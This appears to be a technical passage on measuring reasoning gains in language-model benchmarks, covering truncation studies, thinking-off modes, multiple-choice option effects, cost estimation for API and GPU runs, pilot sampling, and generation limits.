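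To measure how much reasoning helps, an evaluator has to stop it early or switch it off. Researchers have done both with recent models, and in most of these tests reasoning adds more than 10 points on GPQA-Diamond and about 4 on MMLU-Pro. Some of the gain on any multiple-choice exam comes from using the answer options.

### Telling a reasoning model to think step by step

In *The Decreasing Value of Chain of Thought in Prompting*, a Wharton School report, Meincke, Mollick and colleagues (2025) tested what effect the old instruction "Think step by step" still has. They compared it with a prompt telling the model to answer directly, without any explanation or thinking. They asked each model the GPQA-Diamond questions 25 times per condition, because a single response per question hides how much a model's answers vary.

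Among the three reasoning models, the step-by-step instruction raised average accuracy by 2.9 points for o3-mini and 3.1 for o4-mini, but lowered it by 3.3 for Gemini 2.5 Flash. The requests took 20% to 80% longer, or about 10 to 20 seconds each. The non-reasoning models in the same report gained between 4.4 and 13.5 points.

Meincke and colleagues also counted how many questions each model answered reliably. With the instruction, the share of questions that Gemini 2.5 Flash got right in all 25 trials fell by 13.1 points, and the share it got right in at least 90% of trials fell by 7.1 points. The only notable improvement was for o4-mini, where the share of questions it got right in a majority of trials rose by 5.6 points.

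The response times suggest that the instruction did so little because the reasoning models were still reasoning when told not to. If an extra 10 seconds was an 80% increase, the "direct" request already took about 12 seconds, and a smaller percentage means it took even longer. The ordinary models took 5 to 15 extra seconds, an increase of up to 600%, so their fastest direct answers took at most two or three seconds. The Wharton figures therefore show that the instruction helps a reasoning model little, but they cannot show how much the model's own reasoning helps.

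### Stopping the reasoning early

In *Truncated Reasoning Under a Budget*, Wang, Xue and colleagues (2026) collected full traces from seven reasoning models, including DeepSeek V4 Pro, Qwen3.7 Plus and GPT-OSS 120B. They used all of GPQA-Diamond and 500 questions from each of four other benchmarks: MMLU-Pro, SuperGPQA (graduate-level questions from 285 disciplines), MedQA (medical exam questions) and MedXpertQA (harder medical questions).

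They then worked out what each model would have scored under a range of reasoning budgets. If a trace had ended within the budget, they kept the model's own answer. Otherwise, they cut the trace at the budget and forced an answer. For five of the models, they sent the unfinished trace back in a new request with thinking switched off and asked for a letter immediately. For the other two, they closed the reasoning block and had the model complete a line beginning "Answer:". With a budget of zero, the model received only the question and the options.

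The results in the table are averages over all 35 combinations of model and benchmark. Cost is given as a percentage of the cost of letting the model finish, and includes the extra request for the forced answer.

| Reasoning budget (tokens) | Accuracy | Cost |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 53.4% | 4.7% |
| 500 | 65.5% | 22.2% |
| 1,000 | 70.1% | 31.4% |
| 1,500 | 71.7% | 38.3% |
| 2,000 | 73.1% | 43.4% |
| 4,000 | 75.0% | 57.7% |
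| 8,000 | 76.2% | 73.8% |
| 16,000 | 76.8% | 88.3% |
| 32,000 | 77.2% | 96.4% |
| 64,000 | 77.1% | 101.3% |
| No cut | 76.9% | 100% |

Reasoning raised scores by 23.5 points in total. The first 500 tokens added 12.1 points, about half the gain, for 17.5% of the cost of a full run. Raising the budget from 4,000 tokens to 64,000 added 2.1 points for another 43.6% of that cost. A full run cost an average of $4.44 per 1,000 questions, and a run with a 1,500-token budget cost $1.46.

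Runs with the largest budgets score slightly higher than the uncut runs because some uncut runs never produced a valid answer, and a forced answer is sometimes right. The extra requests are also why compute use can exceed 100%.

These figures probably understate how much a short trace helps. The models had no warning of the cut, so nothing prompted them to reach a conclusion early. They may also be poor at answering from unfinished work. The study's main purpose was to test a separate decision model, which reads the end of the cut trace and picks an option without writing any text. At 1,500 tokens it scored 75.8%, compared with 71.7% for the models' own forced answers. However, the decision model scored 68.0% with no trace, so some of its advantage comes from its ability to answer questions without one.

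### Where long traces earn their cost

The averages hide large differences between benchmarks. The next table compares full runs with forced answers at 1,500 tokens, averaged over the seven models. A cut can only change the score on questions where the trace was still running, so the last column gives the overall loss divided by the share of those questions, which is a rough estimate of the loss per cut question.

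| Benchmark | Full run | Cut at 1,500 tokens | Loss | Finished within 1,500 tokens | Loss on cut questions |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPQA-Diamond | 88.3% | 72.9% | 15.4 | 36% | about 24 |
| SuperGPQA | 66.3% | 59.7% | 6.6 | 50% | about 13 |
| MMLU-Pro | 86.1% | 84.3% | 1.8 | 73% | about 7 |
| MedXpertQA | 48.9% | 47.5% | 1.4 | 36% | about 2 |
| MedQA | 95.1% | 94.1% | 1.0 | 80% | about 5 |

Limiting reasoning lowers scores on MMLU-Pro and MedQA only slightly, partly because the models had usually finished before reaching the limit. On MMLU-Pro, the median trace from DeepSeek V4 Pro was only 172 tokens long. When models reason freely on these two exams, most of the compute goes to a minority of long traces that rarely change the result.

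The models finished within 1,500 tokens on 36% of questions on both GPQA-Diamond and MedXpertQA, but stopping them there lowered the score by 15.4 points on GPQA-Diamond and 1.4 on MedXpertQA. Some of the longest traces in the study were on MedXpertQA, where the median for Qwen3.8 Flash was 7,833 tokens, and most of that text did little to raise the score. Trace length is therefore a poor guide to whether the extra reasoning helps.

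The likely explanation is the same as for ordinary models: many GPQA-Diamond questions require a chain of calculations or deductions, while difficult medical questions depend more on recalling the relevant fact.

The pattern is similar when SuperGPQA questions are grouped by difficulty label. At 1,500 tokens, accuracy fell by 1.6 points on easy questions (69.1% to 67.5%), 4.6 on medium ones (67.7% to 63.1%) and 15.6 on hard ones (61.0% to 45.4%). Of the 167 hard questions in the sample, 157 were in science or engineering. Wang and colleagues added this breakdown after seeing the main results and call it exploratory.

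Each trace is also a single sample, so small differences in these tables, such as the one between MedQA and MedXpertQA, may be due to chance, but the gap between GPQA-Diamond and the medical exams is too large to be due to chance.

### Switching thinking off in the same model

Many current models let the user turn reasoning off or choose how much the model reasons. This allows a more direct comparison, because the same model answers the same questions at each setting.

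Four sources from 2026 have suitable results. *DeepSeek-V4*, the technical report on two models from the Chinese company DeepSeek, includes scores with thinking off and at high effort. *Path-Lock Expert*, a paper on separating thinking and non-thinking modes, includes results for the small model Qwen3-4B. In *HRBench*, Ning, Liu and colleagues tested six models with controls for thinking. Wang and colleagues ran OpenAI's GPT-6 Luna at four effort settings. The table uses "none" and "high".

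| Model | Benchmark | Thinking off | Thinking on | Gain | Tokens, off | Tokens, on |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V4-Pro | MMLU-Pro | 82.9% | 87.1% | 4.2 | not given | not given |
| DeepSeek-V4-Flash | MMLU-Pro | 83.0% | 86.4% | 3.4 | not given | not given |
| Qwen3-4B | MMLU science and maths | 84.5% | 90.3% | 5.8 | 612 | 2,338 |
| DeepSeek-V4-Pro | GPQA-Diamond | 72.9% | 89.1% | 16.2 | not given | not given |
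| DeepSeek-V4-Flash | GPQA-Diamond | 71.2% | 87.4% | 16.2 | not given | not given |
| GPT-6 Luna | GPQA-Diamond | 64.9% | 88.1% | 23.2 | 123 | 2,006 |
| Qwen3-4B | GPQA-Diamond | 42.8% | 53.1% | 10.3 | 1,504 | 7,615 |
| Qwen3.5-9B | GPQA-Diamond | 53.0% | 54.5% | 1.5 | 3,100 | 15,900 |
| GPT-6 Luna | SuperGPQA | 53.4% | 67.1% | 13.7 | 89 | 1,071 |
| GPT-6 Luna | MedXpertQA | 42.4% | 53.0% | 10.6 | 69 | 924 |
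| GPT-6 Luna | MedQA | 91.4% | 95.6% | 4.2 | 66 | 311 |

The order of the benchmarks is much the same as in the truncation experiment, except that MedXpertQA now shows a substantial gain. Luna's results at intermediate effort settings explain the difference. It scored 53.4% on MedXpertQA at low effort, with 331 tokens per question, and medium and high effort added nothing, so only a short trace is needed for the gain on that exam. On GPQA-Diamond, low effort gave 85.1% with 559 tokens, which is most of the gain from high effort, at $0.31 per 1,000 questions instead of $1.03.

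Luna's 85.1% is also well above the 72.9% that the seven reasoning models averaged on GPQA-Diamond when cut off at 1,500 tokens. Luna is a different model, so the comparison is weak evidence on its own, but it is consistent with the idea that a model does better when it plans for a short trace than when a long one is cut off.

The ordinary models that Sprague and colleagues tested in 2024 scored close to chance on GPQA-Diamond with or without CoT. Models now know enough science for reasoning to make a difference there, but it still helps little with pure recall. *Incompressible Knowledge Probes* (2026) compares 30 pairs of models with thinking off and on, using questions about facts of increasing obscurity. Thinking raised accuracy by 2.3 points on average and made no difference for the most obscure facts. Individual results ranged from a loss of 11.0 points for Claude 3.7 Sonnet, probably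 because it declined to answer more often, to a gain of 17.3 for DeepSeek V4 Pro.

### What a model writes with thinking off

The MMLU-Pro gains in the table look small next to the 17.7 points that GPT-4o gained on the same benchmark from a CoT prompt. One reason is that turning thinking off removes only the separate reasoning block. Many models still work through the problem in the answer itself, so their "thinking off" scores are not direct-answer scores.

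Lei, Lin and colleagues (2026), in *Thinking Inertia*, measured how often this happens. They ran six models, including DeepSeek-V4-Flash and GPT-5.4, with thinking switched off or as close to off as each model allowed, and had another model judge whether the text before the answer contained a step of inference. Restating the question didn't count. Five human annotators checked a sample and agreed with the judge 98.8% of the time.

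On MMLU and MMLU-Pro, 45.6% of responses contained explicit inference. When the prompt also required the final answer without any reasoning, the figure fell to 5.4%. Qwen3-4B and Qwen3-32B answered every question, while the other four models answered only a sample, so the two Qwen3 models account for about 87% of the responses and largely determine both percentages.

Models differ widely in how often they give only the answer. On MMLU's humanities questions, Qwen3-32B did so 95.5% of the time and DeepSeek-V4-Flash 1.7% of the time. On science and mathematics questions, even Qwen3-32B did so only 36.4% of the time. The DeepSeek rows in the table therefore mostly compare a long trace with a short written explanation, and a short explanation already provides much of the benefit of CoT on MMLU-Pro.

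When built-in reasoning is off, telling a model to think step by step works again. Most of the models went back to writing out their reasoning when told to, although GPT-5.4 still mostly gave only the answer on multiple-choice questions. The Wharton result therefore applies only to models with built-in reasoning turned on.

The strict instruction not to reason lowered scores as well as shortening responses. The four models with downloadable weights averaged 77.7% accuracy on multiple-choice questions with thinking off, and about 72.7% when the prompt also banned reasoning, calculated from the differences that Lei and colleagues report. An evaluator who treats the off mode as a direct answer would miss these 5 points of CoT gain.

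Some models still write long answers with thinking "off", which can distort a comparison with full thinking. Ning and colleagues report six models' average scores across GPQA-Diamond and four mathematics and coding tests. Two of the models wrote fewer than 1,000 tokens per question at their lowest setting, and full thinking raised their averages by 11.9 points (gpt-oss-20B) and 24.5 points (Seed-OSS-36B). The other four wrote between 1,700 and 14,000 tokens per question with thinking "off", and full thinking changed their averages by between -6.9 and +3.7 points.

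The low gain for Qwen3.5-9B on GPQA-Diamond may also be due to a generation limit that cut off many traces before the answer. The model averaged 15,900 tokens per problem here, compared with 116,200 in OckBench.

Further training can blur the two modes even more, because developers now also train models to do better with thinking off. In *Thinking Leakage*, Liu and Honavar (2026) examined three small models trained this way. They averaged each original model's internal activity in each mode and used the difference between the averages as the direction separating thinking from not thinking. Training had shifted the off mode along this direction. When they reversed the shift during generation, the nine improved versions they analysed lost between 42% and 79% of their gains from training. The tests were competition mathematics problems, so the percentages may not carry over to multiple-choice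 exams. Still, a higher score with thinking off can mean that the model has started thinking again.

### How visible options change the measurement

A multiple-choice score also depends on when the model sees the options. Suppose a question asks for the whole number *x* for which *x*³ − 4*x* = 15, with the options 2, 3, 4 and 5. A model with room to reason can try each option and find that 3 works, because 27 − 12 = 15, without solving the equation. A model that answers directly cannot test the options in writing, so this shortcut mainly benefits models that reason.

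Elimination can raise a score even when it doesn't settle the answer. If a model fully solves a share *s* of the questions and, on the rest, rules out *e* wrong options out of *k* and guesses among those that remain, its expected score is

*s* + (1 − *s*) / (*k* − *e*).

With *s* = 0.6 and four options, guessing alone gives 0.6 + 0.4/4 = 70%. Ruling out two options gives 0.6 + 0.4/2 = 80%. With ten options, as on most MMLU-Pro questions, ruling out two gives only 65%, and the model would have to rule out eight to reach 80%.

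Raman, Lundy and Leyton-Brown (2025), in *Reasoning Models are Test Exploiters*, tested how much this matters, using 15 benchmarks and 25 models with up to 72 billion parameters. They presented questions in five ways:

- The model reasons and answers in its own words, with no options.
- The model sees the options and then reasons.
- The model sees the options, one of which they have replaced with a version of "none of the above", and then reasons.
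- The model reasons without the options, then sees them and chooses.
- The model reasons without the options, then sees them with "none of the above" among them and chooses.

In the two-stage versions, ordinary models had to choose a letter at once, while reasoning models could reason again after the options appeared.

Models above roughly 50 billion parameters scored 20 to 30 points higher when they saw the options before reasoning than when they had none. Lucky guesses explain only part of this gain. Raman and colleagues adjusted for them by multiplying each free-text score by 0.75 and adding 0.25, which is the formula above with four options and no elimination, and reasoning models still tended to do better with the options. Picking the option nearest to a wrong result accounted for only about 23% of the cases in which a reasoning model was right with options and wrong without them. Some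 small models did worse with options, apparently because plausible wrong answers misled them.

Multiple-choice scores remained a good proxy for free-text performance when models reasoned only before seeing the options. The clearest evidence comes from the Qwen3 models, because Raman and colleagues could switch off the models' thinking for the second stage. They counted a question as correct if the model got it right either in free text or when matching its result to an option. Even with this generous scoring, the Qwen3 models scored lower than when they could reason with the options in view.

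The "none of the above" versions test elimination more directly. A model that has solved the problem should choose "none of the above" when its answer is not listed. When the right answer was missing, the 70-billion-parameter version of DeepSeek-R1 did so 58% of the time and chose a wrong option otherwise. When the right answer was present, it rarely chose "none of the above". Most reasoning models lost 10 to 20 points when this option appeared in the second stage.

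The size of the gap is less certain than its existence. Free-text grading can mark a correct answer wrong because of its format, and Raman and colleagues could only use questions whose answers a program can check. Checking the options is also a legitimate skill, and someone who only wants to rank models on an exam may not mind that the models use it.

Lei and colleagues found a similar gap on a narrower set of questions, those from MMLU and MMLU-Pro with numerical answers. When they removed the options, Qwen3-32B's accuracy with thinking off fell from 77.8% to 52.6%. Guessing among four options on the questions it missed would raise the free-text score to 64.5%, which leaves 13 points of the drop unexplained. Some of that may come from the 1,024-token limit on responses, since the model wrote out its reasoning more often when it had no options.

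To measure how well a model solves problems, an evaluator can withhold the answer options until the model finishes reasoning, then show them with thinking turned off and ask for a letter. The second request adds only a few output tokens. This works only for questions that make sense without the options, which excludes any that ask "which of the following". After removing those and other unsuitable items, Raman and colleagues kept 7,130 of MMLU-Pro's 12,032 questions.

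## Estimating what the reasoning will cost

Reasoning that adds four points on MMLU-Pro can cost a few dollars or a few hundred, depending on the model. Before starting, an evaluator knows the number of questions, the length of the prompts and the provider's prices, but not how much the model will write. A small trial run is the best way to estimate that.

### The formula and a worked bill

Companies that sell access to models charge by the token, at one price for input (the prompt) and a higher one for output. For a set of models *m*,

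cost = Σ *N* · *k* · (*I*ₘ · *p*ₘ + *O*ₘ · *q*ₘ), summed over *m*,

where *N* is the number of questions and *k* the number of samples per question. *I*ₘ and *O*ₘ are the average input and output tokens per request, and *p*ₘ and *q*ₘ are the prices of one input token and one output token. Reasoning tokens count as output, even when the provider hides the trace.

Suppose an evaluator runs all 14,042 MMLU test questions, with 200-token prompts, on a model that costs $10 per million input tokens and $50 per million output tokens. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra* page lists these prices for the company's September 2026 flagship. The input comes to 2.8 million tokens, or about $28.

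| Output per answer | Input cost | Output cost | Total, 1 sample | Total, 32 samples |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 token | $28 | $0.70 | $29 | $921 |
| 250 tokens | $28 | $176 | $204 | $6,515 |
| 3,000 tokens | $28 | $2,106 | $2,134 | $68,300 |

Prompts account for nearly all of the cost when a model answers directly, but only about 1% when it writes reasoning traces of 3,000 tokens. With traces that long, an error in their estimated length causes almost the same percentage error in the total cost. Taking 32 samples per question, for majority voting or to average out random variation, multiplies the total by 32.

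The first row is not achievable with some models. GPT-6 Astra's lowest reasoning setting is "low", so an evaluator cannot count on it to give a one-token answer.

Discounts and price changes can alter these totals. OpenAI charges half price for batch requests, which suit an evaluator who doesn't need the answers immediately, so the $2,134 run would cost $1,067. Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5.2* page lists prices of $8 and $40 for its newest model, down from $10 and $50 for its predecessor. At the new prices, every figure in the table would fall by a fifth.

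### Cached input

When many requests begin with the same text, the provider can keep its intermediate results for that text and charge less for reading it again. This is cached input. OpenAI calculates the charge with a separate term for it, so *I* · *p* in the formula becomes

(new input tokens × input price) + (cached input tokens × cached price).

For GPT-6 Astra, cached input costs $1 per million tokens instead of $10, although storing the text the first time costs $12.50.

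Caching helps most with few-shot prompts. Suppose MMLU's five solved examples add 1,000 tokens to each prompt. Without caching, they would add $140 to the bill. But all the questions in a subject share the same five examples, so the provider needs to store only 57 blocks of text, one per subject. Storing these blocks and reading them back for the remaining questions would cost about $15. The evaluator should run the questions subject by subject, because the stored text expires. Anthropic keeps it for five minutes at the standard storage price, or for an hour at a higher price.

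Caching saves a much smaller share of the bill when the reasoning is long. In the 32-sample run, the evaluator sends each question 32 times. If the provider caches prompts as short as 200 tokens, the input cost falls from $899 to about $122. When the traces average 3,000 tokens, that reduces the total bill by only about 1%.

### Open-weight models on rented processors

An evaluator who downloads a model and runs it on rented graphics processors pays for time instead of tokens:

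cost = hours × hourly price of the machine.

The hours depend on throughput, the number of tokens the machine generates per second across all the requests it is handling. For example, on a machine that rents for $20 an hour and generates 5,000 tokens per second, the 42 million output tokens of the 3,000-token run would take about 2.3 hours and cost about $47. The 250-token run would take 12 minutes and cost about $4.

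Those figures leave out the time spent loading the model, fixing errors and waiting for the last few responses. The wait can be long with reasoning models, because a few very long traces may keep the machine running after the rest have finished, with most of its capacity idle. Throughput also falls as traces lengthen, so the evaluator should measure it on responses of realistic length.

### Why list prices mislead

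Someone comparing models on price alone assumes that they all write roughly the same amount. In *The Price Reversal Phenomenon*, Chen, Zhang and colleagues (2026) tested this assumption on eight models, using 11,872 questions from nine sets of tasks. The tasks included GPQA-Diamond, 3,000 questions from MMLU-Pro, competition mathematics, programming and factual recall. They defined each model's list price as the sum of its input and output prices, then compared the ranking by list price with the ranking by actual cost.

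Eight models make 28 pairs, or 252 comparisons over nine tasks. In 55 of them (21.8%), the model with the lower list price cost more to run. The share was lowest on open-ended chat (10.7%) and highest on MMLU-Pro (32.1%), where these were the results:

| Model | List price, input + output, per million tokens | Cost of 3,000 questions | Reasoning tokens per question |
|---|---|---|---|
| MiniMax-M2.5 | $1.50 | $4.84 | 1,152 |
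| GPT-5 Mini | $2.25 | $7.32 | 988 |
| Gemini 3 Flash | $3.50 | $219.47 | 23,830 |
| Kimi K2.5 | $3.60 | $44.40 | 4,513 |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | $6.00 | $7.84 | 2 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | $14.00 | $110.47 | 2,669 |
| GPT-5.2 | $15.75 | $35.15 | 601 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | $30.00 | $74.01 | 609 |

Gemini 3 Flash has the third-lowest list price but the highest bill, 6.2 times that of GPT-5.2. For example, both models solved one competition problem correctly, using a similar method and writing final answers of similar length. But GPT-5.2 used 461 reasoning tokens and Gemini 3 Flash used 11,749, so Gemini's answer cost 2.5 times as much.

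The headline rate includes comparisons with Claude Haiku 4.5, which ran without extended thinking while the other seven models reasoned. The published costs show that Haiku was the cheaper model to run in 25 of the 55 reversals, including the most extreme case that Chen and colleagues report, in which Gemini 3 Flash cost 28 times as much as Haiku despite a lower list price. Among the seven reasoning models, 30 of 189 comparisons (16%) reversed, and 16 of those 30 came from two pairs with almost the same list price: Gemini 3 Flash with Kimi K2.5, and Gemini 3.1 Pro with GPT-5.2.

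In the remaining 14 reversals, one model's list price was nearly double the other's or more. Nine of the 14 were on MMLU-Pro and the programming test. A large difference in list price is therefore usually a fair guide to which of two reasoning models will cost more, though it is much less reliable on MMLU-Pro. It is a poor guide to how much more that model will cost.

To check that reasoning was responsible, Chen and colleagues recalculated every bill without charging for reasoning tokens. They measured agreement between the two rankings with Kendall's τ, which is 1 when the rankings agree on every pair and −1 when they disagree on every pair. The average τ over the nine tasks rose from 0.563 to 0.873, and the number of reversals on MMLU-Pro fell from nine to two. However, this calculation used existing responses. A model with its thinking switched off might write a longer answer, as many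 do, and the evaluator would pay for the extra text.

### The same question at different prices

A model's cost also varies from run to run. Chen and colleagues ran three models six times on each of 60 competition problems, with identical prompts. On one problem, GPT-5 Mini's longest run used 9.7 times as many reasoning tokens as its shortest. The largest ratio on any problem was 2.9 for GPT-5.2 and 2.0 for Gemini 3 Flash.

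These are the worst cases for single questions. Much of the variation cancels out over a whole benchmark. When GPT-5 Mini ran the same question repeatedly, the standard deviation averaged 38% of that question's mean. If 60 questions had similar lengths and varied independently by that much, their total would vary by about 5%.

Differences in cost between questions matter more for planning a budget. For Gemini 3.1 Pro and GPT-5.2, the standard deviation of the cost per question was more than twice the mean on several tasks, which happens when a few questions produce very long traces. For Haiku without thinking, it was between 19% and 64% of the mean.

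A question's text is a poor predictor of how much the question will cost to answer. Chen and colleagues tried to predict the cost of individual questions from prompt length, and their average error was $0.0394, against $0.0398 for guessing each model's mean cost. Using the costs of the five most similar questions reduced the error to $0.0306, but for Gemini 3.1 Pro even that method explained almost none of the variation in cost.

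### What a large test suite costs

Artificial Analysis, which independently tests language models, publishes what its evaluations cost. The early figures here come from *Benchmarking Costs Climb*, a news item from the education company DeepLearning.AI. In early 2025, running seven benchmarks cost $109 on GPT-4o, which produced 5.5 million tokens, and $2,767 on the reasoning model o1, which produced 44 million. Artificial Analysis spent about $5,200 on 12 reasoning models, or roughly $430 each, and about $2,400 on more than 80 non-reasoning models, or roughly $30 each.

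By late 2025, the suite cost $859 on GPT-5.1, $1,201 on Gemini 3 Pro and $1,498 on Claude Opus 4.5, according to *Claude Does More With Fewer Tokens*, also from DeepLearning.AI. Claude was the most expensive even though it generated the fewest tokens, 48 million against 81 million for GPT-5.1 and 92 million for Gemini. Neither a low token count nor a low price per token is a reliable guide to the total cost.

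The cost of a full run then rose steeply. The Decoder's *Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 costs twice as much* puts the June 2026 cost at $4,970 for Claude Opus 4.8 and $9,940 for Claude Fable 5. Humanity's Last Exam, a benchmark of very hard questions, accounted for about $2,200 of the Fable 5 total, the most Artificial Analysis (2026) had recorded for any model on that benchmark.

Artificial Analysis now also reports cost per task. For the current suite, its *GPT-6 Astra* page gives $6.24 per task at the highest effort setting, and its *Claude Fable 5.1* page gives $10.85 at that model's best-scoring setting. The two models have the same list price, but Fable 5.1 generated 110 million output tokens on the suite and Astra generated 54.3 million. Astra also scored higher, 57 against 50.

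The effort setting matters about as much as the choice of model:

| GPT-6 Astra's effort setting | Index score | Output tokens for the suite |
|---|---|---|
| Low | 43 | 10.3 million |
| Medium | 52 | 18.2 million |
| High | 55 | 25.6 million |
| Extra high | 55 | 32.3 million |
| Max | 57 | 54.3 million |

The range was even wider for Claude Fable 5.1 on an earlier version of the suite. Artificial Analysis (2026) counted 13.1 million output tokens at low effort, for a score of 58, and 143.7 million at max effort, for a score of 66.

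Multiplying Artificial Analysis' cost per task by the number of tasks does not give the total cost, because the figure is a weighted average. The company calculates the average cost of a task within each benchmark, then averages the benchmarks according to their weight in the overall score. *Intelligence Benchmarking Methodology* gives the same 15% weight to 3,000 short factual questions as to 91 office tasks drawn from four multi-week projects. The published cost of running the suite also excludes repeats, although the company runs several of the benchmarks three or five times.

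Figures from different months may not be comparable. In September 2026, Artificial Analysis' *GPT-6 Astra ties leadership with Claude Fable 5.1* (2026) put Astra at $3.26 per task at max effort. By late November the figure was $6.24 at the same token prices. Astra's score had also changed, which suggests that the tests were different. None of the nine benchmarks in the current suite is a plain multiple-choice exam, and several involve long sessions with tools. The figures are useful for comparing models, but of little use for estimating the cost of running MMLU.

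### Cheaper answers, dearer evaluations

Bills are rising even though the price of AI is falling quickly. Gundlach, Lynch and colleagues (2025) measured both trends in *The Price of Progress*, using price data from April 2024 to late 2025. For each model, they multiplied the tokens used on a benchmark by the prices at the time, which accounts for the longer traces of reasoning models. They then estimated how the cost of reaching a fixed score changed over time, using only models that no earlier model had beaten on both score and cost.

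On GPQA-Diamond and competition mathematics, the cost of reaching a given score fell by a factor of roughly 5 to 10 per year. On GPQA-Diamond, it fell 31-fold per year for the highest range of scores and 1.7-fold for the lowest. But the cost of running the benchmark on whatever models were current stayed flat or rose. Gundlach and colleagues attribute this to demand for better results, which led to larger models and longer reasoning.

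In the summer of 2026, about five weeks after Claude Fable 5 came out, Artificial Analysis (2026) found two other models that scored within three points of it and cost about a third as much per task. Six weeks later, Fable 5.1 set a new record and cost 20% more per task than Fable 5. Evaluators can expect their costs to fall each year if they need only a fixed level of ability, but not if they always test the newest models at full effort.

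### Running a pilot

Old bills and list prices are unreliable guides, so the evaluator should measure output length directly by running 50 to 100 questions on every model in the comparison. This pilot has to use the same prompt, effort setting and generation limit as the full run. The questions should be a random sample, not the first 100 in a file sorted by subject.

For each response, the evaluator records the input and output tokens the provider billed, and whether it reached the generation limit. The mean output length goes into the cost formula. The median can be far too low, since a few long traces may account for much of the bill.

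The uncertainty follows from the spread of the lengths. If *s* is their standard deviation in a pilot of *n* questions, a 95% range for the true mean is roughly

mean ± 1.96 · *s* / √*n*.

Suppose a pilot of 100 MMLU questions gives a mean of 3,000 output tokens and a standard deviation of 4,500. The 95% confidence interval for the mean is then 3,000 ± 882 tokens. Each extra token in the average output adds about $0.70 to the cost of the full run, so the projected cost is $2,134, plus or minus about $620. The pilot costs about $15. A 50-question pilot would leave a margin of about $880, while a 400-question pilot would reduce it to $310 and cost about $61. If the full run takes 32 samples per question, the margin from a 100-question pilot grows to almost $20,000, which would justify a larger pilot.

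If the standard deviation is twice the mean, as in the worst cases that Chen and colleagues measured, 100 questions give a margin of about 39%. If the standard deviation is half the mean, 50 questions give 14%. On a small benchmark the margin shrinks by a factor of √(1 − *n*/*N*), because the pilot has already covered part of the full run. The factor is 0.7 for 100 of GPQA-Diamond's 198 questions.

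The formula treats overspending and underspending as equally likely, but a small sample can easily miss the rare, very long traces. A safer method is to resample the pilot by drawing 100 lengths at random, allowing repeats, taking their mean, and repeating this a few thousand times. The middle 95% of those means gives a range that reflects how lopsided the data are. This range still cannot account for kinds of questions missing from the pilot, so the evaluator should keep some money in reserve.

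A high percentile, such as the 95th, shows how long the longest ordinary responses are, which helps in choosing a generation limit. A pilot of 100 questions has about five responses above that point and one of 50 has two or three, so neither is large enough to estimate the 99th percentile well. If many responses reached the limit, their recorded lengths would underestimate the cost under a higher one. A limit of 32,000 tokens would cap the cost of the MMLU run at about $22,500. Raising the limit doesn't necessarily increase token use, since most responses end on their own.

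If the settings stay the same, the pilot responses can count towards the full run. The evaluator can send the remaining questions in random order too, and compare the cost so far with the projection after every few hundred questions. If the money runs out early, the finished questions are still a fair sample of the benchmark.

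## Setting the generation limit and scoring unfinished answers

A generation limit caps the compute an evaluation uses, but a limit that is too low also lowers the scores. A response that stops at the limit often contains no answer, and most scoring software marks it wrong. A model that needed another hundred tokens then gets the same mark as one that could not solve the problem.

### How a low limit looks like inability

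In *Inference for Reasoning Models*, Verma (2026) ran Qwen3-8B, with thinking mode off, on all 1,319 GSM8K questions at seven generation limits. Only the limit changed between runs.

| Generation limit (tokens) | Accuracy | Truncation rate |
|---|---|---|
| 8 | 0.08% | 100.0% |
| 16 | 1.36% | 100.0% |
| 64 | 2.27% | 100.0% |
| 128 | 4.85% | 99.1% |
| 256 | 51.55% | 59.2% |
| 512 | 92.04% | 3.0% |
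| 1,024 | 93.18% | 0.2% |

The 256-token score is misleading without the truncation rate next to it, because the model failed about half of the grade-school word problems mainly by running out of tokens. When Verma raised the limit from 256 to 1,024 tokens on a subset of 512 questions, 197 wrong answers became right and no right answer became wrong.

Truncated responses can still be correct. At a limit of 256 tokens, only 40.8% of responses finished, yet 51.55% were correct, so at least 10.75% of all responses were truncated but correct. In those cases the model had presumably reached the answer and was still writing. Scoring software should therefore check truncated responses for an answer before treating them as unanswered.

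### What a higher limit costs

Raising the limit may add very little compute, because most responses end on their own. In a second sweep, Verma raised the limit from 1,024 tokens to 4,096, and average output rose about 1%, from 290.4 tokens to 293.3. The final answer changed on 7 of the 1,319 questions, going from right to wrong on one and from wrong to right on none.

An evaluator can work out the most that a higher limit could cost before paying for it. Only responses that hit the old limit can get longer, so if a share *t* of them did, raising the limit from *L*₁ to *L*₂ adds at most

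*t* · (*L*₂ − *L*₁)

tokens to the average response. In Verma's case that is 0.002 × 3,072, or about 6 tokens, and the actual increase was 2.9. Suppose instead that 5% of responses to the 14,042 MMLU questions hit a limit of 8,192 tokens. Doubling the limit would add at most 410 tokens per question, or about $290 at $50 per million output tokens.

Reasoning models need a far higher token limit before their scores level off. *On the Token Value Inequality in Efficient Reasoning* (Zeng, Hua and colleagues, 2026) tested six recent models at limits from about 1,000 to 32,000 tokens. The table shows results for three of them on two mathematics benchmarks.

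| Model | Benchmark | Accuracy at 8K | At 16K | At 32K | Mean tokens at 32K |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Flash | MATH-500 | 92.4% | 98.6% | 98.6% | 2,830 |
| Gemini 3 Flash | AIME 2025 | 53.3% | 93.3% | 93.3% | 8,332 |
| Qwen3-Next-80B | MATH-500 | 83.0% | 95.2% | 97.8% | 4,185 |
| Qwen3-Next-80B | AIME 2025 | 16.7% | 56.7% | 83.3% | 16,183 |
| Qwen3.6 Plus | MATH-500 | 64.8% | 80.4% | 96.2% | 8,812 |
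| Qwen3.6 Plus | AIME 2025 | 0.0% | 10.0% | 56.7% | 25,812 |

Gemini 3 Flash's scores had levelled off by 16K on both benchmarks. Qwen3.6 Plus's AIME score was still rising steeply between 16K and 32K, so its 56.7% is probably still too low. AIME 2025 has only 30 problems, so each is worth 3.3 points, but the differences here are much larger than that. A limit that suits one model or benchmark can be far too low for another, and using the same limit for every model can change their ranking.

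### Separate limits for the trace and the answer

A reasoning model writes its trace before its answer, so a limit on the whole response cuts off the answer first. Verma also ran Qwen3-8B on GSM8K in thinking mode with a limit of 256 tokens. Every trace used all 256 tokens, so no response contained an answer section. Accuracy was still 8.4%, so the scoring software must have picked the correct numbers out of unfinished traces.

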